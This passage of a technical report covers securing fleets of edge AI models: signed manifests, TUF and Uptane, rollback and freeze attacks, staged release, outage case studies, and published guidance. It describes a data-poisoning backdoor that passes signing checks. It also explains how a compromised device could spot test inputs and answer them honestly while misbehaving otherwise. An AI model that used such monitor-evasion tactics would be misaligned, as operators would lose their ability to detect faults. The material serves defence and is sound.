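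7. The site stores the number 42 where an attacker cannot lower it, and from then on refuses anything older. This prevents a rollback attack, in which someone installs an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw.

*A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) provides the file format that RFC 9124 does not define, and gives the order in which a device should make its checks. The document was still a draft in June 2026.

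If version 42 turns out to be faulty, the operator can't simply reissue version 41, because devices refuse old versions. Instead, the operator can sign a manifest numbered 43 that lists the files of version 41. The draft also allows a device to return to its previous version automatically if the newest one fails. This keeps the site working, but an attacker who can make the new version crash may be able to force the device back to the old one.

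### What the signature has to cover

The weights are only one of several things that determine a model's answers. An attacker who cannot change them may achieve as much by changing something else:

- The tokenizer splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number. If someone swaps the numbers for "open" and "closed", the model misreads every sentence that contains either word.
- The prompt template adds standing instructions to each request, such as what the telephone model may tell callers.
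- Preprocessing prepares the input, for example by rescaling the brightness of each pixel. A vision model that expects values from 0 to 1 will give nearly useless answers if it receives values from 0 to 255.
- The configuration holds thresholds, labels and similar settings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives the example of an attacker who raises the trigger for a safety alarm from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch.

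The Centre advises operators to sign models, policies, configuration files and the logic of AI agents, and to check the signatures before loading them. Oesch and colleagues would also sign the software that runs the model and the settings of the AI processor. Some settings, such as a shop's opening hours, differ between sites, so the operator must either sign a separate manifest for each site or leave those settings unsigned and strictly limit what they can change.

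The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for signing AI models that corresponds to the first three steps above. The signer hashes the files in a model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. A tokenizer in the same folder therefore gets the same protection as the weights, but a prompt template stored elsewhere does not. The specification covers only signing, so an operator needs other mechanisms to refuse old versions and notice missing updates.

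A signature covers only the exact files that were signed, so engineers who compress a signed model have to sign the result again. An operator who gives every device a different model to defend against cross-node attacks has to sign every variant.

#### Model files that can run code

The order of the checks matters most for files that can run code when a program opens them. Files in pickle, the Python format behind the ShadowMQ flaw, can do this, and developers also use pickle for models. A site that opens a pickle file before checking its signature may run an attacker's code. Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which holds the weights and a description of them but no code.

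*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, reports that only 6.6% of those released with weights use safetensors. This figure should be treated with some caution because it is surprisingly low for a format that became the default in 2023. Not all of the other 93% can run code, since some use formats such as GGUF, which llama.cpp loads. An operator who wants a model available only as a pickle file can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine and sign the result. A malicious model in safetensors can still give harmful answers, but opening the file should not let it take over the machine unless the loading software has a flaw.

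### Why one signing key is not enough

If a manifest expires after a week, the operator has to sign a new one every week, even when the model has not changed. The easiest solution is to keep the signing key on a server that renews the manifest automatically, but an attacker who breaks into that server can sign any model. A key kept in a safe is much harder to steal, but someone has to take it out every week to sign the new manifest.

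The Update Framework (TUF), a general design for secure software updates, solves this problem by giving different tasks to different keys. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software. TUF has four main roles:

- The targets role signs the list of approved files, with their hashes and sizes.
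- The snapshot role signs a record of which lists are current, so that an attacker cannot combine lists from different releases.
- The timestamp role frequently signs a short statement that identifies the latest snapshot.
- The root role signs the list of keys that the other roles use, and can replace a stolen key.

A site first fetches the timestamp statement. If it points to a new snapshot, the site fetches that, then the list of approved files, and finally the files themselves. The timestamp key has to be online because a server signs with it automatically. Someone who steals it cannot approve a new file and can only keep telling sites that their current release is the latest. TUF forbids online keys for any role that sites ultimately rely on to decide which files they may install.

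A role can also require several signatures. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year, and the thefts are independent. If approving a model takes two of three keys, the chance that thieves get enough of them in a year is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The operator can lose one key and still approve models. The extra security disappears if all three keys are on the same computer, and it shrinks if the keyholders sign whatever the build system sends them.

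The targets role can delegate part of its authority. A supplier of camera models might get a key that sites accept only for camera models, so someone who stole it could not use it to replace the telephone model.

With these measures, an attacker who reaches an edge fleet's control plane could choose among approved models but could not add a new one. The attacker might still shut down the sites, as in the KA-SAT attack.

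#### Two repositories for vehicles

A modern car can contain more than 100 small computers, called electronic control units, and the carmaker has to choose a compatible set of updates for each car. This requires an online system that signs instructions for individual cars, which seems to bring back the vulnerable online key.

Uptane, a version of TUF for vehicles, uses two repositories. The director repository specifies what each car should install and signs these instructions with keys that are normally online. The image repository holds the software and signed descriptions of it, and the carmaker should keep this repository's keys offline. The car's main control unit installs an update only if the signed information about it from both repositories matches. An attacker who takes over the director can therefore offer the main unit only software that the carmaker has already approved, though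 possibly in combinations that do not work together.

This arrangement would suit an edge operator well, with the control plane acting as the director and the model registry as the image repository. Uptane makes an exception for control units with little computing power, which may check only the director's instructions, and this exception is a weak point.

### Five attacks against three schemes

The table compares a plain signature, a signature that also covers a version number and expiry date, and a TUF-style system that requires several offline keys to approve a file. The first two use a single online key for everything.

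| Attack | Plain signature | Signature with version and expiry | Threshold roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a file in transit | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Rollback to an old, flawed version | Succeeds | Stopped if the site remembers the newest version | Stopped on the same condition |
| Someone keeps a site from updating | Succeeds, and the site may not notice | Blocks the update, but the site notices at expiry if its clock is right | The same, but the site can notice sooner because timestamps can expire quickly |
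| A thief steals an online key | Thief can install any model | Thief can install any model | Thief can hide new releases but cannot approve a model |
| The operator properly signs a poisoned model | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

No scheme can deliver an update over a connection that an attacker has cut. At most, it can let the site detect that something is wrong.

To see why the last attack succeeds, suppose somebody adds 500 pictures to a public dataset, all showing stop signs with a yellow sticker and all labelled as speed limits. A developer trains a vision model on the dataset, and the model learns to misread any stop sign with such a sticker. Its accuracy on ordinary test pictures stays high, so the operator approves it. The hash matches the backdoored weights, the version number is new, the expiry date is in the future, and all the keyholders have signed. Every site installs the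 model because it correctly passes every check.

These checks confirm that a file matches the one the operator approved, so they pass a model that already contained a backdoor when it was approved. TUF does not examine the contents of the files it delivers. More signatures would help only if the signers tested the model separately and at least one of them tried the trigger, a stop sign with a yellow sticker. The file that crashed Cloudflare's network was also authentic. Uptane explicitly excludes from its scope malware inside a trusted package and compromise of the systems that build the software.

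### What formal analysis has shown

Researchers have tested the designs of several update systems with programs that search for any sequence of messages that leads to an attack. The researchers usually assume that an attacker can read, block, change and replay messages but cannot break the cryptography.

Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, checked eight security properties of Uptane 2.1 under nine sets of assumptions about the attacker, focusing on the small control units that check only the director's instructions. Their programs found all five known vulnerabilities and six new ones, which the Uptane standards body acknowledged. They also report proofs that no attack is possible for 14 combinations of property and attacker. For example, with all of Uptane's optional protections switched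 on, an attacker who controls only the connections outside the car cannot install their own software or an older version.

One attack the paper describes, a freeze attack, needs no stolen key. Many control units have no accurate clock, so they rely on an outside source for the time. The attacker blocks the time messages and keeps replaying old instructions. If the unit carries on with the last time it received, the instructions never appear to expire. Uptane's documents gave conflicting advice about whether a unit should carry on in this situation, and the standards body was still working on a correction when the paper appeared.

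Another attack requires the director's online keys and access to the car's internal network. The main control unit would detect a mismatch between the director and the image repository, so the attacker bypasses it and sends forged instructions straight to a small unit, which checks only the director's signature and accepts the attacker's software. Cheap cameras behind a shop's gateway would be open to the same attack if the gateway alone ran the full set of checks.

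Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates*, report more reassuring results for another vehicle system, UniSUF. They proved that it keeps secret data confidential, accepts only authentic software and refuses obsolete versions. One of them, Kim Strandberg of Volvo, helped design the system. The proof assumes that every part of the system has the correct time, that the car left the factory with the right root certificate, and that attackers can delay messages only for a limited period. An attacker who can block time messages indefinitely violates two of these assumptions, so the proof does not show that UniSUF would withstand a freeze attack.

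Even a sound design gives little protection if developers leave parts of it out. In a 2023 study described by Hagen and colleagues, Kirk and others tested Uptane on real hardware and showed that freeze attacks become possible when a product omits the expiry checks. Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system that Toyota, Ford and other carmakers use, had an incomplete version of Uptane in 2024. Lorch and colleagues report that it lacked core features, including some of the checks on signed instructions. They also found that leaving out two optional version numbers makes a rollback attack possible again.

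The code itself can also have flaws. X41 D-Sec's *Source Code Audit on The Update Framework* (2022) found four vulnerabilities, one of medium and three of low severity. That is a good result for security software, but an audit of TUF's code does not cover what an operator builds around it.

These studies looked at vehicles and general-purpose software, and none tested a fleet that distributes AI models. Their findings about protocols should still apply, because the protocols handle a file of weights like any other file. Only a test of a particular camera or edge server can show whether it makes all the necessary checks.

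### What provenance adds

A signature shows who approved a file but not how it was made. Provenance covers that history. For the telephone model, it could identify the public model the developer started from, the training data, the training code, the machine that compressed the weights and the tests the result passed.

In-toto, a framework from 2019 that extends TUF, can verify that an authorised party performed each step. An attacker who swaps the weights between training and signing would then also have to forge the record of a step. TUF protects a single repository, but an organisation may fetch files from several, and TUF cannot prove which one supplied a given file. An attacker can exploit this by putting a malicious package in a public registry under the same name as a private package. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) proposes a signed record of which registry distributed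 each file, for use alongside TUF and in-toto.

An intruder on a build server, such as the one who put malware on Verkada's, might be able to sign false records. Microsoft therefore recommends checking the build system the same way as the machine that will run the model, with attestation that leads back to trusted hardware. This makes forgery harder, but the attacks that extract attestation keys from server processors would undermine these records too.

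Provenance records are particularly useful after something has gone wrong. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends that operators keep a bill of materials for each model where possible, listing the origin and version of its components. If a dataset turns out to contain planted pictures, an operator with such records can find every model trained on it and every site that runs one of those models. Without the records, the operator might have to investigate the whole fleet.

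A complete and truthful record can still describe a dangerous model. In the stop-sign example, the record would list the right dataset with its correct hash and confirm that the authorised developer used it, but it would not show that 500 of the labels were false. Microsoft makes the same point about documents that a model consults while it is running. A signature can prove where a document came from, but the text may still contain instructions that mislead the model. Oesch and colleagues conclude that testing a model's behaviour is the main way to detect a backdoor if the model comes through the official release process.

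### Revocation when devices are offline

An operator that discovers a stolen key or a bad model must tell every site to stop trusting it. Connected sites can receive the message within minutes, but a vehicle in an underground garage or a sensor on a ship may not receive it for weeks. Uptane notes that vehicles offline for long periods can miss updates, including key changes.

Suppose an operator replaces a stolen signing key on Monday, and a delivery robot that has been offline since Sunday comes back on Friday. If the thief controls the first network the robot joins, they can block the operator's message about the replacement and offer a malicious model signed with the old key. An expiry date on the list of trusted keys limits this attack, because only the holders of the root keys can renew the list. An expiry date on the manifest does not, because the thief can choose it. If the list lasts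 seven days, the thief has at most a week after the robot last received a new one. The robot also needs a clock that the thief cannot stop or turn back.

Withdrawing a bad model is harder because the device may already be running it. The operator can make the permission to run a model expire, but this requires the same compromise between security and availability as attestation. With a 30-day limit, a ship that spends six weeks at sea would lose its model for the last 12 days. With a 60-day limit, the ship would keep its model for the whole voyage, but a device that went offline just before the operator withdrew a bad model could keep running it for almost two months.

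The right limit depends on what the model does. A shop can manage without a model that counts customers, but shutting down a heart monitor may do more harm than leaving a suspect model in place. For disconnected sites, Microsoft recommends running the checks locally and postponing risky operations that the site cannot verify. Moran and colleagues add that if a manufacturer goes out of business or stops supporting a device, the device's last valid firmware should have no expiry date, since no replacement will come.

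An operator can carry revocations to isolated devices on a USB stick, because the signatures protect them on any route, but this is slow for a fleet with hundreds of unstaffed sites. As Oesch and colleagues note, revocation can cut off a captured device from future updates and keys, but it cannot recall weights that someone has already extracted.

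## Limiting and reversing damage across a fleet

A bad model that the operator has signed passes every check at every site. The operator can still limit how many sites install it and how long they run it. Suppose a release reaches 200 sites evenly over ten hours. If somebody notices a fault and stops the release after one hour, 20 sites have the bad version. A ten-second release would reach all 200 before anyone could react.

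### Staged release

To replace the telephone model in stages, the operator might first install the new version at two of the 200 sites and wait for a set period, called the bake time, while monitoring software compares crashes, delays and errors there with those at the other 198. If the figures stay within agreed limits, the release moves on to 10 sites, then 50, then the rest. If they don't, the control plane restores the old version.

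*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes a similar system. Changes go through a test environment first because obvious defects are easy to find there, but that environment cannot fully reproduce the real network's hardware mix and load. The decision to continue a rollout has a time limit because other releases are waiting, and comparisons with the rest of the fleet are noisy.

A crash shows up at once, but wrong answers take longer to find. If the old model is wrong 2% of the time and the new one 3%, the operator needs about 1,750 checked answers from the pilot sites for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the new model is wrong 2.1% of the time, the operator needs about 156,000. Two sites that handle 2,000 calls a day between them would produce enough answers in a day in the first case and in 11 weeks in the second, but someone would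 also have to determine which answers were right.

Models add a difficulty that *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes as little studied. Operators often retrain a model because its inputs have changed, so they compare the old and new versions while conditions are still shifting. The data that prompted the retraining may also have damaged the new model.

Some faults appear only after the bake time. In October 2025, a faulty configuration spread through Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that delivers websites from edge sites. According to mohitmishra786, in *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*, the fault was in background clean-up work, so machines crashed after passing their health checks. Microsoft has since changed the system to process a configuration fully before releasing it. An attacker could produce the same delay with a backdoor that does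 nothing until a certain date. The earlier table is based on the assumption that staged release always stops an attack at the first 5% of sites, which cuts the average share of users affected from 10.4% to 1.5%. If it stopped only half of the attacks, the average would be about 6%.

### What Cloudflare changed after November 2025

Before its outage of 18 November 2025, Cloudflare released software in stages, starting with its own employees and then free customers, but it sent out configuration, including the bot detector's feature file, all at once. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan it published a month after the outage, reports that a new setting reached 90% of servers within seconds.

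By then the same weakness had caused another outage. On 5 December, engineers were raising a memory limit in stages to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. They found that an internal testing tool could not handle the higher limit, so they turned the tool off through the instant system. The emergency switch they used had never been applied to that type of rule, and it exposed an old bug. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the change took about a minute to spread everywhere and that the first automated alerts came two minutes later.

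The December fault affected 28% of web traffic because it occurred only where the older proxy ran with a common set of rules. The newer proxy, written in another programming language, did not have the bug, but it was the one that crashed in November.

| | 18 November 2025 | 5 December 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Seconds for each new file | About 1 minute | One address range after another |
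| First failure to first alert | 3 to 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 17 minutes |
| First failure to stopping the cause | About 3 hours | 24 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Share affected | Most core traffic | 28% of web traffic | 25% of customers' own address ranges |
| First failure to full recovery | Under 6 hours | 25 minutes | About 5 hours |

The faulty change in February was part of Cloudflare's repairs, which were still under way. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, and engineers had written a program to automatically remove addresses that customers no longer wanted there. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the program queried the database for address ranges awaiting deletion but left a value blank, so the database returned every range. The program then began deleting them all. *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing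 Complexity, 2026) notes the irony that work meant to improve reliability contributed to the failure.

The program worked through the list gradually, so an engineer could stop it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 address ranges. At that pace, withdrawing them all would have taken over three hours. Undoing the damage took longer than stopping it. Some customers could restore their own addresses, but for about 300 ranges the program had also deleted settings from the edge machines, and engineers had to send those out again. A system meant to make such reversals quick was not yet in use. Tuber and Trumic say the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, though their timeline totals one hour less.

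Cloudflare had finished the programme by May 2026. A new tool, Snapstone, packages configuration changes and releases them in stages, with monitoring and automatic reversal. If a machine cannot read a new file, it keeps using the old one. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would affect at most a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

That is plausible, since staged release is best at catching immediate crashes, but the later incidents don't test it. The February incident came too early to do so. In August 2026, a minor fault affected a monitoring feature of Workers, the service that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare's *Worker's Observarbility Issues* (2026) reports that engineers reversed the change, but the correction did not reach programs whose owners were partway through a gradual release of their own. Those owners first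 had to adjust their release, for example by changing a 50/50 traffic split to 40/60.

### When speed matters more

Both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages came from systems built to respond quickly to attackers. A staged release leaves most sites without the new protection for longer, which matters if attackers are already using the flaw. The first attacker reached the LMDeploy decoy about twelve and a half hours after the main warning. An operator with a fix ready at once could have released it in stages over six hours and finished before that attack, but waiting a day at each stage would have been too slow.

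Threat data are harder to delay because they are updated so often. Cloudflare, for example, rebuilt its feature file every five minutes. With a 30-minute bake time, six versions would be in progress at once, and most sites would be using data half an hour old. For a bot detector, that delay would probably do little harm compared with an outage. Cloudflare concluded that instant global changes are rarely necessary. CrowdStrike's faulty rules crashed 8.5 million machines. If it had sent them to 1% of those machines first and stopped when they crashed, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

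Some checks take very little time. Microsoft added a sacrificial component called Food Taster to Azure Front Door, which tests every change before it reaches production. It also added release stages and lengthened bake times, so customers' changes took longer to spread. Advania's *Azure Front Door*, a summary by a Microsoft partner, says the delays were to return to normal once the safeguards were complete.

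Another way to save time is to run a new version in shadow, where it receives real requests but users get only the old version's answers. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (2025) describes a guardrail system that does this continuously. Engineers never alter a deployed version, so a new one cannot disrupt the old one, and a central program can switch between them instantly. An edge site would need enough memory for both versions, such as 8 gigabytes for two 4-gigabyte models, which a server can easily provide but a camera often can't.

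### Independent groups and separate credentials

Cloudflare now runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Workers has several such copies. Updates go first to the one that serves only free customers, and they reach the most critical groups more slowly. Cloudflare still released often under this system, starting more than 50 Workers releases in one week, with successive releases overlapping. Microsoft has been dividing Azure Front Door into small cells for the same purpose and plans to finish in June 2026, according to Advania.

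An edge operator could divide 200 sites into ten groups of 20, each with its own control plane and keys. The groups also need different release dates, because this separation would do little against a bad model that all ten installed on the same morning. The first group should include every type of hardware in the fleet, or a fault that affects only one type may not appear until later. A hospital would reasonably prefer to update last, but it would then also wait longest for security fixes.

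Separate credentials limit what an intruder can do after compromising one site. Oesch and colleagues recommend giving each device its own credentials and limited authority, and letting no device sign releases for the fleet. If all 200 sites share a password and a thief extracts it from one, the operator has to replace it everywhere. Until every site has the new password, either the thief keeps access or the sites still using the old password lose it. With separate passwords, the operator only has to cancel the stolen one. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also recommends credentials that expire quickly and renew automatically, so that a stolen one soon stops working even if nobody notices the theft.

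### Returning to a good version, or working without the model

A site can return to an earlier model fastest if it still has the file. Downloading 4 gigabytes at 100 megabits per second takes more than five minutes, and much longer if 200 sites download it at once. The earlier version must also be good. In the Azure Front Door outage, staff blocked all configuration changes at 17:30 UTC and began sending the "last known good" configuration ten minutes later, according to InfoQ (2025). But mohitmishra786 reports that staff had to edit that saved configuration by hand, and that machines then took four hours to reload their data. Microsoft has since set a recovery target of about ten minutes. It also blocked customers' configuration changes for a week while it added safeguards.

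Machines that can return to their last good settings without instructions may recover sooner. During an Azure fault on 30 September 2026, some gateways for customers' private connections restored themselves this way at 22:36 UTC. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) shows that engineers linked the fault to an earlier software change at 23:55 and began reversing that change at 01:15. Because a reversal can also go wrong, Microsoft released it in stages, starting with one region.

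A backdoor makes it difficult to tell which version of a model was the last good one. If somebody poisoned the training data a year ago, every version since then may contain the backdoor. Restoring an earlier version also doesn't remove an intruder who controls the machine the model runs on.

Reversing an update is more complicated for machines that move. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) notes that a web operator can send traffic back to the old software, while a robot needs its earlier version restored and its safety policies rechecked. A warehouse robot carrying a load may also have to stop or put the load down before changing models.

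Sometimes the safest fallback uses no model. The Canadian Centre recommends emergency stops, valves with springs that return them to a safe position, and shutdown controls that don't depend on the AI. The telephone service could send callers to voicemail. Cloudflare chooses for each service whether to fail open, letting traffic through with reduced protection, or to block the traffic. Failing open keeps websites running, but it lets an attacker get past a filter by making it fail.

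Staff also need emergency access when ordinary systems are down. In both 2025 outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept engineers from using tools they needed. The company has since created backup access for 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 people in April 2026.

### Test inputs with known answers

An operator can send each site inputs whose correct answers it already knows and investigate sites that get them wrong. These tests matter most for a backdoor in an officially released model, but random inputs are unlikely to reveal one. If the trigger appears in one input in a million, the chance that 10,000 random tests include it is

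1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

A 95% chance of including the trigger takes about 3 million tests. If 200 sites run the same model and each gets a different set of 10,000 tests, the chance is 86%, compared with 1% if every site gets the same set. Even when a test includes the trigger, the failure may go unnoticed, because a model that is normally wrong 2% of the time will already fail about 200 of the 10,000 tests.

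Such tests are much better at detecting widespread damage. If someone has altered one site's model so that 1% of its answers differ from the approved model's, 300 tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one difference. One or two tests would have shown that Cloudflare's older proxy was scoring all traffic as zero. Testers can also look for likely triggers. A few hundred pictures of stop signs with various stickers might reveal the backdoor in the earlier example, even if millions of ordinary street scenes did not.

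A compromised device may recognise the tests if they arrive at the same hour each night, come from the control plane instead of the camera, or reuse the same pictures. An intruder who has kept a copy of the original model can use it to answer anything that looks like a test and use the altered model for everything else. New pictures alone won't prevent this, because the original model will answer those correctly too. The operator has to make tests look like ordinary requests, sending them by the same route at unpredictable times. The intruder must then either answer most ordinary requests correctly or risk discovery.

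### Alarms and quarantine

Monitoring software can also look for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden change in the number of requests or the mix of answers. If one site is compromised in a fleet of 4,400, as many as Akamai has edge locations, an alarm that wrongly flags 0.5% of healthy sites each day will raise about 22 false alarms a day. If it has a 90% chance of flagging the compromised site, only about 4% of its alarms will be genuine. At half an hour per alarm, checking them will take about 11 hours of staff time every day.

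Waiting for a site to raise alarms two days in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every nine days, if false alarms on different days were unrelated. But a broken sensor or a local festival can cause them several days running. Waiting would also lower the chance of catching the compromised site within those two days to 81% and give the intruder an extra day. The Canadian Centre recommends defining normal behaviour separately for each class of device, acting immediately on serious signs, such as a failed integrity check, and reviewing minor ones later.

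Comparing sites with each other does not reveal a bad release that has changed them all in the same way. The operator then needs to compare them with their own past behaviour, or with sites that have not yet received the release.

Whether to quarantine a flagged site depends on what the site does. If 4% of alarms are genuine, shutting down every flagged site makes sense only if leaving a compromised site running does at least 24 times as much harm as interrupting a healthy one. That may be true of a camera that counts shoppers. Oesch and colleagues warn that a false alarm can do as much damage as an attacker if it grounds a healthy drone or cuts off a heart monitor. The Canadian Centre advises smaller organisations to start with basic rules, such as ones that flag new outgoing connections or a busy processor, and to quarantine automatically. For devices like drones and heart monitors, that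 would be dangerous without a fallback.

Instead of shutting down a heart monitor, the operator can revoke its access to other systems but keep it monitoring the patient, with a simple alarm for a dangerously low pulse that does not depend on the model. If a vehicle's vision model becomes untrustworthy on a motorway, the vehicle still needs another way to detect its surroundings until it can stop or hand control to a driver. An attacker who knows which rules trigger a shutdown might also set them off deliberately to disable healthy devices.

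### Devices that are offline during a recall

Staged release also reduces the number of devices that miss a recall. Suppose an operator sends a bad model to all 10,000 of its delivery robots, and 5% go out of contact before the recall. Those 500 robots keep running it. If the operator had sent the model to only 100 robots first and recalled it at that stage, about five would keep running it.

A robot that reconnects should check for recalls before it accepts any work. The control plane should refuse it access to other systems until it has proved, through attestation, that it has removed the recalled model. The Canadian Centre recommends that devices keep some protections that work offline, and that they store their logs and send them later. The operator can then use the logs to find out what a robot did while running the recalled model, unless an intruder has altered them. Remote wiping,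 which the Centre recommends for lost or stolen devices, works only if the device reconnects.

Oesch and colleagues advise deciding in advance what a device may do while nobody can verify it. A delivery robot might be allowed to return to its depot but not to start another delivery. A device that has been out of contact for months may also have missed several releases, and the operator may never have tested a direct update from, for example, version 38 to version 43 at any other site.

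## Expert guidance, surveys and legal duties

Researchers have hardly tested isolation, signed updates or staged release on real fleets of AI devices. Government agencies and standards bodies still have to advise operators, and they draw mainly on experience with ordinary computers and industrial machinery. Their advice is weaker evidence than measurement because it records what experienced people expect to work. But it covers topics that few experiments have examined, such as how to retire an old device or what to put in a supplier contract.

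### The Canadian guidance on edge AI

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote its July 2026 guidance specifically for edge AI. It describes the advice as a baseline and expects operators to add controls wherever a failure would do severe harm. The guidance has three parts, which the Centre calls pillars:

- **Protecting against adversarial use of AI.** Attackers can use AI to attack faster and to change their methods, so operators should look for unusual behaviour as well as known attacks.
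- **Protecting AI systems.** Operators should list their AI devices, sign the models, give each system its own identity and make the models on retired devices unreadable.
- **Protecting users and business processes.** This part covers privacy, physical safety and people's ability to override the AI.

The list of devices should include AI features built into purchased equipment, which the buyer may not know about. The Centre would sort the devices into safety-critical, business-critical and operational, so that staff deal with the most dangerous ones first.

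Only the first pillar has separate advice for small organisations and for specialists. A small organisation can use a managed monitoring service and set an alert for any change in a file's version or hash. Specialists should also collect attestation results and sensor health, and write rules that detect shifts in a model's outputs. The Centre offers no simpler version of its advice on signing or credentials, so a shop with ten smart cameras would depend on its supplier for both. The Centre tells such businesses to concentrate on managing their vendors.

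### Four questions about one roadside camera

The Centre suggests trying the guidance on a single device first, by answering four questions about that device. For example, a camera might watch a pedestrian crossing 12 metres wide. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second needs 10 seconds to cross, and someone walking at 0.8 needs 15. The lights hold the traffic for 10 seconds, and the camera's model adds five more if it detects a person still on the road.

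1. *What decisions does the device make autonomously?* It decides whether to hold the traffic for the extra five seconds. Nobody could approve each decision in time.
2. *What inputs influence those decisions?* The main one is the picture, which anyone in the street can affect, as can dirt and low sun. The model file and the setting that marks out the crossing within the picture also matter.
3. *What happens if the device fails or is compromised?* If it misses a slow walker, the traffic starts while that person is still on the road. If it sees people who are not there, queues build up. An intruder could also watch the street and copy the model.
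4. *What fallback exists?* The signal controller can give everyone 15 seconds without the camera's help. In a 90-second cycle, this costs drivers less than 6% of their time.

The Centre advises operators with weak inputs to improve detection, integrity checks and monitoring. Where the consequences are severe and the fallback is weak, it prioritizes safety mechanisms, network separation and human override. This camera's fallback looks strong, but it works only if the controller detects a fault. The controller can switch to 15 seconds if the camera stops reporting, but a slow walker gets only 10 seconds if a tampered camera keeps reporting an empty crossing. The city could fix this by making 15 seconds the default and shortening it only when a second sensor, such as a radar, also detects an empty crossing.

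The exercise doesn't cover how many devices run the same model (*N*) or what an intruder could reach from a given device (roughly *r*), which is a gap for anyone with a fleet. A city with 300 such cameras could give sensible answers for each and still overlook that one bad update would affect every crossing on the same day.

### How the Canadian advice compares with other guidance

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the joint work of nine agencies from seven countries. Operational technology means systems that control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and traffic signals. The agencies prefer designs in which the industrial network sends data out to the AI without giving it a standing connection back in. They also say that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in such systems. In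 their advice on fallback, they warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard for AI in general and does not treat edge devices separately. It separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The standard builds on the UK government's voluntary code of practice and on earlier guidelines from the British and American agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The table therefore shows the UK baseline in its European form.

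| Control | Canadian Centre | CISA and partners | ETSI, building on the UK code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Yes, for models, settings and agent logic | No | Requires developers to publish hashes, not signatures |
| Segmentation | Yes, between AI and industrial systems | Yes, with data flowing outwards | Requires separation only for development environments |
| Inventory | Yes, sorted by risk | Yes, including parts that rely on the AI | Required, including how assets connect |
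| Monitoring | Yes, including the model's behaviour | Yes, including inputs and outputs | Requires logs, recommends analysing them |
| Manual fallback | Yes, independent of the AI | Yes, to manual control or older automation | No, but recommends being able to restore a known good state |

ETSI's choice of hashes leaves a weakness, because an attacker who takes over the website where a developer publishes a model and its hash can replace both.

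None of the three documents recommends that operators release updates to a few sites first or divide a fleet into groups with separate control planes. In the earlier example of 200 sites, those two measures reduced the average harm much more than halving *p* or *r* did. The agencies probably left them out because they wrote mainly for organisations securing their own systems, rather than for companies that update hundreds of sites at once.

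The three documents agree on many points, but they are not independent. The Canadian Centre and its British counterpart helped write the CISA guidance. Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, also contributed to it.

### Which recommendations rest on measured results

None of the three documents reports a test of its own recommendations. ETSI says its standard combines existing good practice with some new measures. Evidence for each control has to come from other sources, and it is stronger for some controls than for others.

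Signing has the best evidence behind it, from formal analyses of vehicle update systems, though none of them covered an AI fleet. The Canadian Centre advises using trusted execution environments where available, but laboratory results show that these protect much less well against someone with physical access to the machine.

The evidence for segmentation comes from epidemic models and a few incidents, mainly the KA-SAT attack. It makes the advice sensible but doesn't show what share of intruders a boundary stops. The evidence for monitoring consists of calculations of how many test inputs it takes to expose tampering. Nobody has published a detection rate for tampered models in a working fleet.

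The advice to keep an inventory and a manual fallback rests on general practice. An operator cannot recall a model from a camera that nobody has listed, but no study has measured how much harm a good inventory prevents. An operator can test its fallback by switching the AI off during a drill and timing how long staff take to restore normal service.

Surveys of practitioners are another form of expert judgement, but they are useful only if readers know who answered and who paid. *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), from the security company Greenbone, cites an industry survey on how many software producers know about the EU's new product-security law, but gives no sample size, so the percentage is weak evidence. Even a well-run survey of this kind would measure awareness of the law, not the security of the companies' products.

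### What EU law requires

All this guidance is voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It became law in December 2024 and takes effect in stages. As of December 2026, its main requirements were still due to apply from 11 December 2027 (Stanislavova, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Manufacturers will then have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, keep a list of the products' software components, and fix flaws without delay. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

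The manufacturer must also provide free security updates for a support period that reflects the product's expected life. This period must be at least five years, unless the product is expected to be used for less time. A manufacturer that expects its roadside camera to work for ten years should therefore plan on about ten years of updates.

One set of duties already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines:

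- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem;
- a full notification within 72 hours;
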